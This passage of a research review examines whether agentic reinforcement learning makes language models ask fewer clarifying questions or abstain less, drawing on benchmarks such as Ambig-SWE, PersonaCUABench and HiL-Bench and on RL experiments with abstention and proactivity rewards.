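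Laubrock went further than comparing published checkpoints and ran a training experiment. He added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's judgments improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on chat messages. A small set of examples can therefore have a large effect that does not carry over to other kinds of text, which is a reason to test clarification on several kinds of request.

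### Tool use in OLMo 3

OLMo 3's reinforcement learning is reasoning training, not agentic training. The prompt lists for the Think and Instruct RL stages contain mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, but no tool-use tasks. For the code tasks, the developers run the model's program against test cases to calculate the reward.

Tool-use training in the Instruct branch starts with SFT, which includes examples of a model calling functions. One group of these examples records agents using real tools, for instance to answer questions about scientific papers. Each example in this group has only one user message, followed by several exchanges between the agent and its tools, so the group can't teach a model how to use a reply to a clarifying question. It may instead teach the model to search for missing information with its tools, which is sensible when a paper contains the answer but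 doesn't help when only the user knows it.

Later stages added little to function calling. The 32B Instruct model scored 57.0 on the BFCL benchmark after SFT, 58.6 after DPO and 58.8 after reinforcement learning. If OLMo 3 Instruct asks fewer questions when it has tools, the cause is more likely to be imitation during SFT than reinforcement learning. Evidence about agentic reinforcement learning has to come from other models.

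## Released agentic models on underspecified tasks

OLMo 3's developers did no agentic reinforcement learning, but many recent open-weight models have gone through it. Several benchmarks now test such models on tasks with information removed. Most of the models ask few questions unless the prompt encourages it, and one, Qwen3-Coder, asked none in a test where it could question a user. No published study appears to run an agentic model and its parent in the same agent software with the same way of asking the user. The existing results therefore show how released agents behave, but not whether agentic training caused that behavior.

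### Agentic models and their parents

These are the most plausible candidates for a before-and-after pair:

| Earlier → later model | Is the earlier model the parent? | Added training | User or ask tool in the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B → DaisyRose-27B | Yes | RL on about 1,200 long agent tasks | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 Flash → Ultramarine 1 Flash | Yes | RL on professional office tasks | Unknown |
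| Qwen3-32B → DeepSWE-Preview | Apparently | RL on software tasks, with reward from unit tests | Apparently neither |
| Kimi K2 Instruct → K2 Thinking | Unconfirmed | More reasoning and tool-use training | Unknown |
| Qwen3 → Qwen3-Coder 480B | No | Separate pretraining on code, then agentic RL | Unknown |

DaisyRose has the clearest lineage. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes 18 days of reinforcement learning on sessions of up to a million tokens, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. PyTorchKR's *RadixArk, 과제 1,200개 강화학습만으로 Qwen3.8-27B를 다듬은 DaisyRose-27B 공개 (feat. Miles)* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, adds that RadixArk used no supervised fine-tuning or distillation and kept the parent's chat template. A researcher could therefore give both models identical prompts.

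Even this pair has a weakness, because Qwen3.8-27B was already a strong agent. It scores 91.3 on SWE Bench Pro v2, a test of software repair, compared with 94.7 for DaisyRose. Qwen had probably already trained it with agentic reinforcement learning, so the pair would show the effect of additional agentic training. If the parent had already learned not to ask for clarification, further training might reduce its asking only slightly. DeepSWE-Preview has a milder version of the same problem, since the last training stage of its parent, Qwen3-32B, included some multi-step tool use.

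Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training on work that no unit test can check, such as due-diligence memos and litigation chronologies. A grader that reads the whole memo could give credit for flagging a missing fact. Outsiders would need the weights to compare the model before and after agentic reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether the weights are public.

Kimi K2 Instruct was already an agentic model when Moonshot released it, so it can't serve as the "before" model. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, whereas the largest open-weight general Qwen3 model has 235 billion, so the two must have come from different pretrained networks. DeepSeek V3.2 went through agentic training, but DeepSeek did not publish the checkpoint from just before that training.

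The closest thing to direct evidence is two examples in *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which describes a content-safety model and compares responses from before and after agentic reinforcement learning. Asked to identify a scholar connected with the embalmed monks of a Vietnamese pagoda, the earlier checkpoint declined to answer, while the later one searched in several steps and found the name. In a business task, the earlier checkpoint gave its judgment immediately, while the later one first called the tools that the workflow required.

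Abstention went down in the first example, which was an improvement because the answer was on the web. But two chosen examples can't show how often a drop in abstention is an improvement.

### Software issues with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) starts from the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary without the crucial details. For instance, one summary mentions a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 but doesn't name the method.

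A second GPT-4o instance played the person who had reported the issue. It had the issue's full text, the developers' discussion and the paths of the files to change, and it answered only from these. If they didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information. The model under test worked in OpenHands, open-source agent software that let it edit files, run commands and message the user.

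In one experiment, each model received either the full issue or the summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to ask if anything was unclear. The moderate prompt told it to check carefully for missing details first, and the strong prompt told it that success depended on having them all. The table gives the share of issues on which each model asked for clarification, first for summaries and then for full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 is a closed model, included for comparison.

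| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |

Llama asked often but almost at random, with a d′ close to 0 under every prompt. DeepSeek-V2 told the two kinds of issue apart fairly well under the neutral prompt (d′ of about 1.0), but asked far less when the prompt encouraged questions, which is hard to explain. Qwen3-Coder never asked. The researchers counted questions only in the first three turns, so they would have missed any that a model asked later, after exploring the code.

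Qwen3-Coder can ask good questions, though. In another experiment, the prompt required every model to question the user. Qwen3-Coder still tended not to, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only output questions. It then asked an average of 6.0 questions per issue, more than any other model, and solved about 46% of the issues, compared with 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. This was significantly more than it solved from the summaries alone, so asking would have helped it.

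Agentic reinforcement learning is a plausible cause. Qwen has reported training the model on long software tasks, and if those tasks had unit tests but no user, asking a question could never have earned reward. The model also behaved as if it were following a fixed routine. When the user told it which files to change, it often explored the repository again and found the same files itself.

But the model could have learned the same routine by imitation, if Qwen fine-tuned it on records of agents that solved issues without asking. The other two open-weight models are older and differ from Qwen3-Coder in size, pretraining and almost everything else. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic also sells for agentic coding, asked on 82% of the summaries under the strong prompt, so a model can be a capable coding agent and still ask.

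### Browser tasks in a user's own words

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 74 tasks in a web browser. In 38 tasks the agent had to find information, and in the other 36 it had to act on a copy of a real website, for example by booking a stay or sending an email. Another model played users with different ages, jobs and habits, who rephrased each task and often left out requirements. All nine agents had the same tools, including `ask_user`, and could ask up to five questions per task.

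Each task had four such users, so each model had 152 information runs and 144 action runs. The first two columns of figures give the share of these runs in which the agent asked at least one question. The last column covers all of a model's questions.

| Model | Information tasks | Action tasks | Questions about something the user had left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 10% of 31 |
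| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 23% of 64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 42% of 65 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 36% of 55 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 21% of 96 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 33% of 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 33% of 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 27% of 122 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 15% of 158 |

On information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both closed models, asked in more than 5% of runs. But two open-weight models, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B, asked more often than the closed models Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the results don't show that open-weight models in general ask less. Li and colleagues mark only Muse Glimmer as open-source, but the weights of Qwen3.8-27B are public too, and RadixArk (2026) distributes a compressed copy under the Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also usually publish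 their models' weights.

Agents asked questions much more often on action tasks, but mostly to confirm something before doing it. They asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the result first and in 16% of runs where the user told them to go ahead. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't fill a gap in the instructions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked roughly 27 questions about something the user had left out and GPT-6 Astra roughly 24, although GPT-6 Astra asked more than twice as many questions in total.

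Asking few questions on this benchmark is not necessarily a fault, either. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task, its average completion score on the rephrased requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, so the extra questions did not help. One reason is that the simulated users made things up. In the main experiment, 78% of their replies contained details not in the original task, and 9% contradicted it.

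### Search tasks with several possible answers

An agent that searches the web may discover that a request is ambiguous only when the results fit two different people or products. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built 211 multi-step search questions, mostly in Chinese, containing 463 such ambiguities, about 2.2 per question. At each step the agent could search, ask a simulated user or answer.

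The average number of questions per task was low for all the models, including five from developers that usually release their weights:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt that warns of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.49 | 1.19 |

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at the ambiguous points. Agents that searched and then asked the user passed 93.4% of these points on average, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed quickly and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. Tao and colleagues conclude that the persistent searchers had often seen several candidates but did not ask the user. That group's pass rate may also be lower because agents searched more at harder points.

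Still, one would expect persistent searching from an agent whose training rewarded finding answers and never included a user. The behavior also resembles the change in the Yuvion example, but determining whether training produced it would require a comparison with the parent checkpoint.

### Why ranking unrelated agents is not enough

Ranking agents by how much agentic training they have had can't easily replace the missing pairs, because developers rarely disclose the amount. Almost every strong recent model has had some, and the models without any are mostly old and weak, so comparing the two groups would largely measure two years of other progress.

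Agentic models also differ greatly from one another. On the browser information tasks, the share of runs in which the model asked a question ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 23% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models have very probably had extensive agentic training. Differences in pretraining data, fine-tuning examples, preference data or the reward could each account for a gap of that size.

**Agent software and prompts.** An agent's behaviour depends on the software around the model, which supplies the system prompt, the tools and the limit on turns. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 ran in a newer version of OpenHands than the other models, with updated prompts and up to 100 turns instead of 30. Qwen3-Coder's result of zero is therefore easier to compare with Claude Sonnet 4's results than with those of Llama or DeepSeek-V2.

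Some developers also train a model inside their own agent software, as Paper Instruments did with Ultramarine. Testing both models in that software would favour the trained model over its parent, but testing them in unfamiliar software might hide some of the training's effects. If the training software had no tool for asking the user questions, adding one for the test gives the model an option it has never practised using.

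Published scores for parent and child checkpoints may not come from the same test. RadixArk reports that training raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.1 from 5.6% to 12.0%, but according to PyTorchKR, the parent's 5.6% is an outside firm's result on version 4.0.

How often a model asks for missing information can depend heavily on the setting, and so can the gap between models. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and added the same `ask_user` tool to each benchmark's own software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of trials on office tasks and 11% on software repair, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% and 12%, respectively.

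The prompt had a large effect too. On a third set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials when the prompt described a user waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. In the search benchmark, the warning about ambiguity raised GLM-5.1's average from the lowest of the five to the highest.

**Task ability.** A weak agent may fail before it reaches the gap it should ask about. Suppose a checkpoint reaches the gap in 40% of tasks and asks in half of those, or 20% of all tasks. After training, it reaches the gap in 80% of tasks and asks in 30% of those, or 24% of all tasks. Its overall clarification rate has gone up, although it is now less likely to ask when it reaches the gap.

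*Reach or Solve?* (2026) raises the same problem for comparisons of task success. A fine-tuned checkpoint and a reinforcement-learned one given the same task take different actions and end up in different situations, so their results don't show which acts better in the same situation.

Ability can also bias the result in the other direction. A better coding agent can often work out from the repository what a weaker one would have to ask. If it asks fewer questions after training for this reason, the user loses nothing.

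Pu and colleagues dealt with part of this by choosing tasks on which their reference models did reasonably well when nothing was missing. They then ran agents on the incomplete versions to see whether the missing detail mattered. As a trade-off, they excluded some models for low ability or high cost, and all five models they report on are closed.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) separated asking questions from coding. They used the same open-weight coding agent, Seed OSS 36B, throughout and had other models ask the questions before it started work. Without any questions, removing details from the tasks cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Because the coding agent stayed the same, any further difference comes from the questions and their answers. The same setup could be used to compare the questions asked by a parent model and its child, but it wouldn't show whether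 either would stop to ask during its own work.

Researchers could fully test DaisyRose and its parent with existing tools. Qwen3.8-27B is one of the nine models in *PersonaCUABench*, the code is public, and Qwen's 370 runs cost about $187 at list prices, plus an estimated $25 for the simulated users and judges. The information tasks could show little decline in asking, because Qwen asked the user in only 5 of 152 runs. It asked in 39 of 144 runs on action tasks, where a drop to 20 would be unlikely to happen by chance. Researchers would still have to separate requests for confirmation from questions about missing details.

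## Reinforcement-learning runs with a known starting checkpoint

The released agents don't include a pair that isolates agentic training, but several research teams have run reinforcement learning on open-weight models and tested them before and after. In these experiments, the starting checkpoint, tasks and reward are known. Some teams also trained the same checkpoint several times with different rewards or data. Comparing those runs gives the best available evidence about causes, because almost everything else stays the same.

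Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics made models say "I don't know" less often, but adding some unanswerable problems made most of them say it far more often. When agents could question a simulated user, rewarding only success had no clear effect on the researchers' score for good interaction. Adding rewards for good questions and for respecting users' preferences doubled the share of vague software tasks in which the agent asked a question.

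### Mathematics problems with nobody to ask

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruct models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

They tested the models on three sets of questions without an answer:

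- 600 mathematics word problems from UMWP
- 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located
- 246 altered competition problems, which they call SUM

In one altered problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the task is to find it from the average of the rest. The original problem gave the first number in the set. Without it, a model given ordinary training assumed the set had 18 numbers and answered 37.

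The share of UMWP problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered with "I don't know" fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards. This share fell for all four models on all three sets, in some cases by more than 80%.

Shi and colleagues then trained the same four models again with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model answered with "I don't know" after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

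| Starting checkpoint | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

The two models in each row started from the same weights and were trained with the same algorithm, so the unanswerable problems and their reward almost certainly caused the difference. Whether reinforcement learning on mathematics teaches a model to abstain can evidently depend on whether a tenth of the problems are unanswerable. The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when 30% were unanswerable.

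The effect of this reward can be worked out for a single problem. Suppose the model thinks the problem is unanswerable with probability *q*, and would solve it with probability *p* if it is answerable. Saying "I don't know" earns *q* on average, and attempting an answer earns (1 − *q*)*p*, so abstaining pays when

```
q > p / (1 + p)
```

On an easy problem with *p* = 0.9, the model should abstain only if it is at least 47% sure that something is wrong with the problem, but on a hard one with *p* = 0.25, 20% is enough. The reward therefore also encourages "I don't know" on some hard problems that are complete, which may partly explain the lower accuracy. With the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50% instead of 57% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and 85% instead of 90% on GSM8K, but its score on MATH-500 stayed at 72%.

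The near-perfect rates on SelfAware are less impressive than they look because all the answerable test questions were mathematics or physics problems. The test therefore didn't measure whether the model still answered ordinary factual questions. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would also score 99%.

The study counted a response as an abstention only if its final boxed answer was exactly "I don't know", the phrase the prompt had told the models to use when they didn't know. A model that asked the user "Does the set begin with 1?" would have been scored as failing to abstain, and would have received no reward in training even if the problem was unanswerable. The mixture could therefore have reduced clarifying questions while raising the rate of "I don't know".

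The scoring rule may also help explain why the fall was so much larger than the 1- or 2-point fall after Tülu 3's RLVR stage. On AbstentionBench, a model that stops using one phrase but still mentions the gap keeps its score. Shi and colleagues also attached the "I don't know" instruction to every problem. If that included the ordinary training runs, as seems likely, the models saw the instruction on thousands of solvable problems and were never rewarded for saying "I don't know", which would train them directly against the phrase being tested. Most training sets probably contain no such instruction, so ordinary RLVR may reduce abstention less than these runs suggest.

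### Mathematics with the missing fact supplied on request

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, also used mathematics problems, but their training environment replied to the model. They removed one sentence containing a number from half of the training problems. If the model answered "insufficient information" to one of these, the environment gave it the missing sentence and let it continue. If the model tried to solve the problem anyway, it received negative feedback and could try again, for up to four turns in total.

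On an incomplete problem, the model could get 30% of the reward for noticing the gap and 70% for then solving the problem. The reward for noticing halved with each turn the model had already used. If the full reward is 1, a model that spends one turn guessing before it flags the gap and solves the problem gets 0.85. On a complete problem, the model lost 2 points for requesting information it didn't need, twice what a correct answer would earn on that scale.

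The table gives the share of incomplete GSM8K problems in which each model identified the missing information. The prompted models received no additional training, only an instruction that information might be missing. The SFT models learned from the same data.

| Starting checkpoint | Before training | Prompted | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.6% | 45.7% | 64.6% | 90.8% |
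| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the rate for all four models, by up to 86 percentage points, but for three of them the prompt alone produced most of the gain. Those three could already detect an incomplete problem and mainly needed prompting to point it out.

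After training, the models still requested information mainly when a problem was incomplete. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, 96% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's requests were justified, compared with 95% before training. Its accuracy on the ordinary GSM8K test rose from 52.0% to 69.7%. The penalty for needless requests and the equal numbers of complete and incomplete training problems probably both helped.

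This is closer to clarification than Shi and colleagues' experiment, because the model gets a reply and can use it. But saying "insufficient information" is still not asking a question. The environment supplied the missing sentence whether or not the model had worked out what to ask for, whereas an agent with a real user has to work that out itself.

### Software and search agents with a simulated user

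Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, far more than researchers could easily hold with real people, so they train agents with simulated users like those in the agent benchmarks.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to train Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open-weight model that could already use tools. They gave it an `ask_user` tool alongside its tools for reading code or searching documents. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played the users and could see the complete requests. In the software tasks, the agent had to find the functions that needed to change to fix a bug. In the search tasks, it had to answer a question that required several searches.

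A language model had made the requests vague, cutting software issues from an average of 194 words to 11. One search question originally included details about an author's work in Nepal and the United States, a 2021 article and its funding. The vague version was only "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?"

**The three rewards.** The agent's total reward was the sum of three parts:

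- *Productivity* measures success. For search, it is 1 for a correct answer. For software, it is the overlap between the functions the agent names and the right ones.
- *Proactivity* depends on how much effort the agent's questions cause. The agent gains 0.05 if the user can answer all of them from the original request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would force the user to do extra work, such as inspecting the code.
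- *Personalization* depends on the user's stated preference, for example for one question at a time or for multiple-choice questions. The agent gains 0.05 for respecting the preference and loses up to several points for violating it.

The personalization reward can also change how much an agent asks. One type of user wanted at least three questions, and another wanted none.

Sun and colleagues limited the total reward to between 0 and 1 before training on it. In the search tasks, a correct answer already earned the maximum, so the bonus for good questions raised the reward only when the answer was wrong. The penalties lowered it only when the answer was correct, because a wrong answer without a bonus already earned 0.

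The researchers ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. They trained the same checkpoint with different combinations of the three rewards and tested every agent on vague requests. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Rewards used in training | Software: success | Software: proactivity | Search: success | Search: proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
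| Success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Success and personalization | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Success and proactivity | 55.48 | 87.15 | 26.60 | 47.42 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

The second row is the closest to ordinary agentic reinforcement learning. Success improved greatly, while the proactivity score fell by 1.25 points on software and rose by 2.00 on search. These final scores hardly support Sun and colleagues' description of proactivity as gradually declining when they trained on success alone. The search test had 100 tasks with 20 simulated users each, so the standard error of the search difference is at least 1.5 points, and there was apparently only one training run per row. The decline in their training curve might have started from an early peak, or the curve might come from a different set of sessions.

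**Why the proactivity score is not a clarification rate.** Each session scores either 1 or 0, according to these rules:

| Questions the agent asked | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right | 1 (apparently) |
| None | Wrong | 0 |
| Only ones the user could easily answer | Either | 1 |
| At least one other question | Either | 0 |

An agent can therefore raise its score without asking anything, by getting better at the task, or lower its score while asking more, by asking badly. This means a small change in the score is compatible with a large fall or a large rise in asking. Suppose that before training, an agent asks in 50 of 100 sessions, and only 20 of those contain nothing but easy questions. It gets 24 of the 50 silent sessions right, so it scores 20 + 24 = 44. After training, it might ask in only 30 sessions, 10 of them with easy questions only, and get 33 of the 70 silent ones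 right, for a score of 10 + 33 = 43. It could also score 43 by asking in 90 sessions, 40 of them with easy questions only, and getting 3 of the 10 silent ones right.

Sun and colleagues report that the agent trained with all three rewards asked questions more often when requests were vague. Its ask ratio, the share of sessions with at least one question, rose from 50% to 100% in software and from 51% to 85% in search on these requests, and stayed low on precise ones. The average number of questions per software session rose from 0.5 to 1.2. Questions the user couldn't answer became more common and then less common, so the agent seems to have started asking more before it learned which questions were useful.

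The paper doesn't give the same ratio for the agent trained on success alone, but two other results suggest that this agent still asked the user questions. Agents trained on vague software requests with no way to ask questions reached a success score of 44.11, which seems to have been measured after training. The success-only agent reached 56.77, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without getting information from the user.

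The other result comes from preliminary runs that varied the reward for questions:

| Reward for questions | Questions per session | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus or penalties | 4.65 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 90% |
| Bonus and penalties | 1.10 | 93% |

When bad questions carried no penalty, the agent asked nearly six times as many as when they did. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in the main experiment, where removing the proactivity reward led to more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or that required extra work. They describe this agent as lazy because it relied on the user for things it could have found itself. The personalization reward was still active in that run, and may have been in the preliminary ones too, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the success reward. Even so, both suggest that agentic reinforcement learning can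 lead to too many questions when asking them isn't penalized.

The agent trained to locate functions also attempted complete repairs, a harder task. With vague requests, it asked an average of 1.8 questions per session, up from 0.10 before training, and solved about 36% of the issues, up from 29%. With the original detailed issues, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%, a loss of about three tasks out of 100 that could be chance. The starting checkpoint asked far fewer questions here than on the function-finding task (0.10 against 0.5), so the measured effect of training also depends on the task.

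In a study with 33 people who had programming experience, the trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions and gave it an overall score of 3.75, against 3.45 for the starting checkpoint. However, it resolved 71% of the issues, compared with 70% for the starting checkpoint, so participants apparently liked the questions more than they benefited from them. Some complained that the questions were generic, or that the agent went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

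### Ask-F1 and the HiL-Bench experiment

The ask ratio rewards an agent that asks one useless question in every session. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, define a measure that takes the quality of questions into account. Each of their 300 tasks contains several "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can't work out for itself. An agent can ask about them with a tool called `ask_human`. A question is relevant if it targets a blocker. Then

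```
precision = relevant questions / all questions
recall    = blockers resolved by a question / all blockers

Ask-F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant and resolve one blocker each. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that asks two questions and resolves two of the five blockers has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, for an Ask-F1 of 57%. The second agent resolves half as many blockers but scores almost four times as high, because Ask-F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when the two are far apart.

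In half of the tasks the agent repairs software, and in the other half it writes a database query in SQL. Many blockers become visible only after the agent has explored its environment. When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude Opus 4.6's tools for inspecting the databases, its recall on the SQL tasks fell from 61% to 11%. The simulated human is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which either returns the prepared answer to a blocker or replies "irrelevant question". This prevents it from inventing details, as some simulated users do, but also from helping with a reasonable question that has no prepared answer.

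The training experiment started from Qwen3-32B and trained separate models on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks. Each relevant question added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. At the end, the agent also received the share of blockers it had found, but nothing for solving the task. Ask-F1 itself was not used as the reward because it gives a single number at the end and little guidance about individual questions.

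An agent facing four blockers would therefore earn 2.2 by asking one good question about each, and 0 by staying silent, even if it guessed every detail correctly. Its first question is worth asking if the chance of hitting a blocker is above about 15%, since a hit earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, and a miss loses 0.1. But asking indiscriminately can make the total reward negative, and the agent with 50 questions in the example above would end up with −2.6.

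*HIL-BENCH* reports these Ask-F1 scores, from tests on 30 held-out tasks of each kind:

| Test tasks | Before training | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Training on the same kind of task improved both precision and recall. The share of tasks the model solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 11% to 24% on SQL and from 1% to 7% on software. Success could rise even though it wasn't rewarded, because the tasks are almost impossible to complete without the missing details. The software gain amounts to about two more tasks, because there were so few test tasks.

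Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. A simpler explanation is that it learned to use `ask_human`. The starting checkpoint scored 4% on software, which indicates that it asked hardly any useful questions there. Practice with the tool on SQL tasks could raise that score without making the model any better at judging its own uncertainty. Tests on tasks with no missing information would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model with better judgment should rarely ask questions on them. Trinh and colleagues don't report such tests for the trained models.

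The experiment also included no run rewarded for success alone. It therefore shows that agentic reinforcement learning can increase useful questions when it rewards them, but not what the same training would do with a success-only reward.

Newer agents do much better on the benchmark. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, solving about 80% of the tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 61%. The best result in Trinh and colleagues' original comparison was 24%. Changes to the evaluation may explain part of the increase, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original comparison and 38% on the later leaderboard. Still, agents can hardly solve these tasks without asking questions, and the leading models have very probably had a great deal of agentic reinforcement learning. Such training is therefore compatible with asking useful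 questions, at least when the prompt tells the agent that a human is available.

### When a reward for success favours asking

When the training environment includes a user, rewarding only success can make a model ask the user more questions, because a user's reply can turn a failure into a success. This happens only if the model already asks sometimes and makes good use of the replies.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports experiments that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that require gathering information over several turns, including medical cases, and rewarded only the final result. The reward rose during training, but the model's choice of questions did not improve and sometimes got worse. The paper's explanation is that a good question earns little extra reward if the model fails to take the answer into account.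 When the researchers replaced the model's handling of the answers with a stronger one, good questions were much more closely related to reward. A user was available throughout, so having one in the environment isn't enough for a model to learn to ask better questions.

If a model almost never asks questions, GRPO has few chances to reinforce asking, because it can only reinforce questions that appear in the attempts it compares. When a model asks in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight include a question. At 50%, more than 99% of groups contain attempts both with and without questions. Seed-OSS started at about 50%, which probably made it much easier to train than a model like Qwen3-Coder, which never asked in *Ambig-SWE*. Rewarding questions doesn't solve this by itself. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* adds a reward for questions whose answers make the correct result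 more likely, but notes that this reward gives no signal for attempts without questions.

Rewards for particular kinds of question can also come too rarely to have an effect. *Not Every User Says It All* tested a bonus for questions that repair a gap in what the user has said. The bonus gave a different signal from the success reward in only 2% to 7% of groups, and it did not change success on new tasks. The agent already asked in 76% of cases where a user had left out an identifier, such as a booking number. Its main weakness was in recognising which requirements of the task were still open, so it had little to gain from asking more often.

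By contrast, *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only the format and quality of clarifying questions, as scored by a judge model. Success on a set of travel and restaurant bookings rose from 25.63% to 46.17%, and conversations did not get longer. The training dialogues had been made ambiguous on purpose, so almost every group could provide a useful signal about questions. The same design would be risky on a mixture of clear and unclear requests, because rewarding good questions but not task completion could teach a model to ask when it should act.

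Training a model to clarify requests may also reduce the number of questions it asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask about details missing from image requests. The reward was the share of hidden details that the model recovered, and some of the simulated users ran out of patience and stopped answering. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model produced images significantly closer to the intended ones than the starting checkpoint did, and asked significantly fewer questions. A researcher who measured only the number of questions would have mistaken this improvement in clarification for a decline.

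These experiments let us roughly predict the direction of the effect from the training set-up. Models trained without a user and rewarded only for answers should abstain less, as they did in Shi and colleagues' ordinary runs, and probably ask less too. If there is a helpful user and no penalty for questions, a model that already asks sometimes is likely to keep asking, and may ask too much. Penalties reduce the number of questions and improve their quality, while credit for finding missing details increases the number of useful questions if the model asks often enough to earn it.

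The prediction for agents trained without a user is the least tested, even though it matters most for coding agents. Sun and colleagues trained agents on vague software requests with no way to ask questions, but reported only how well the agents did the task. If they had given the agents the `ask_user` tool after training, they could have compared the agents' ask ratio with the starting checkpoint's 50%.

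## How the prompt and the scoring change the measured difference

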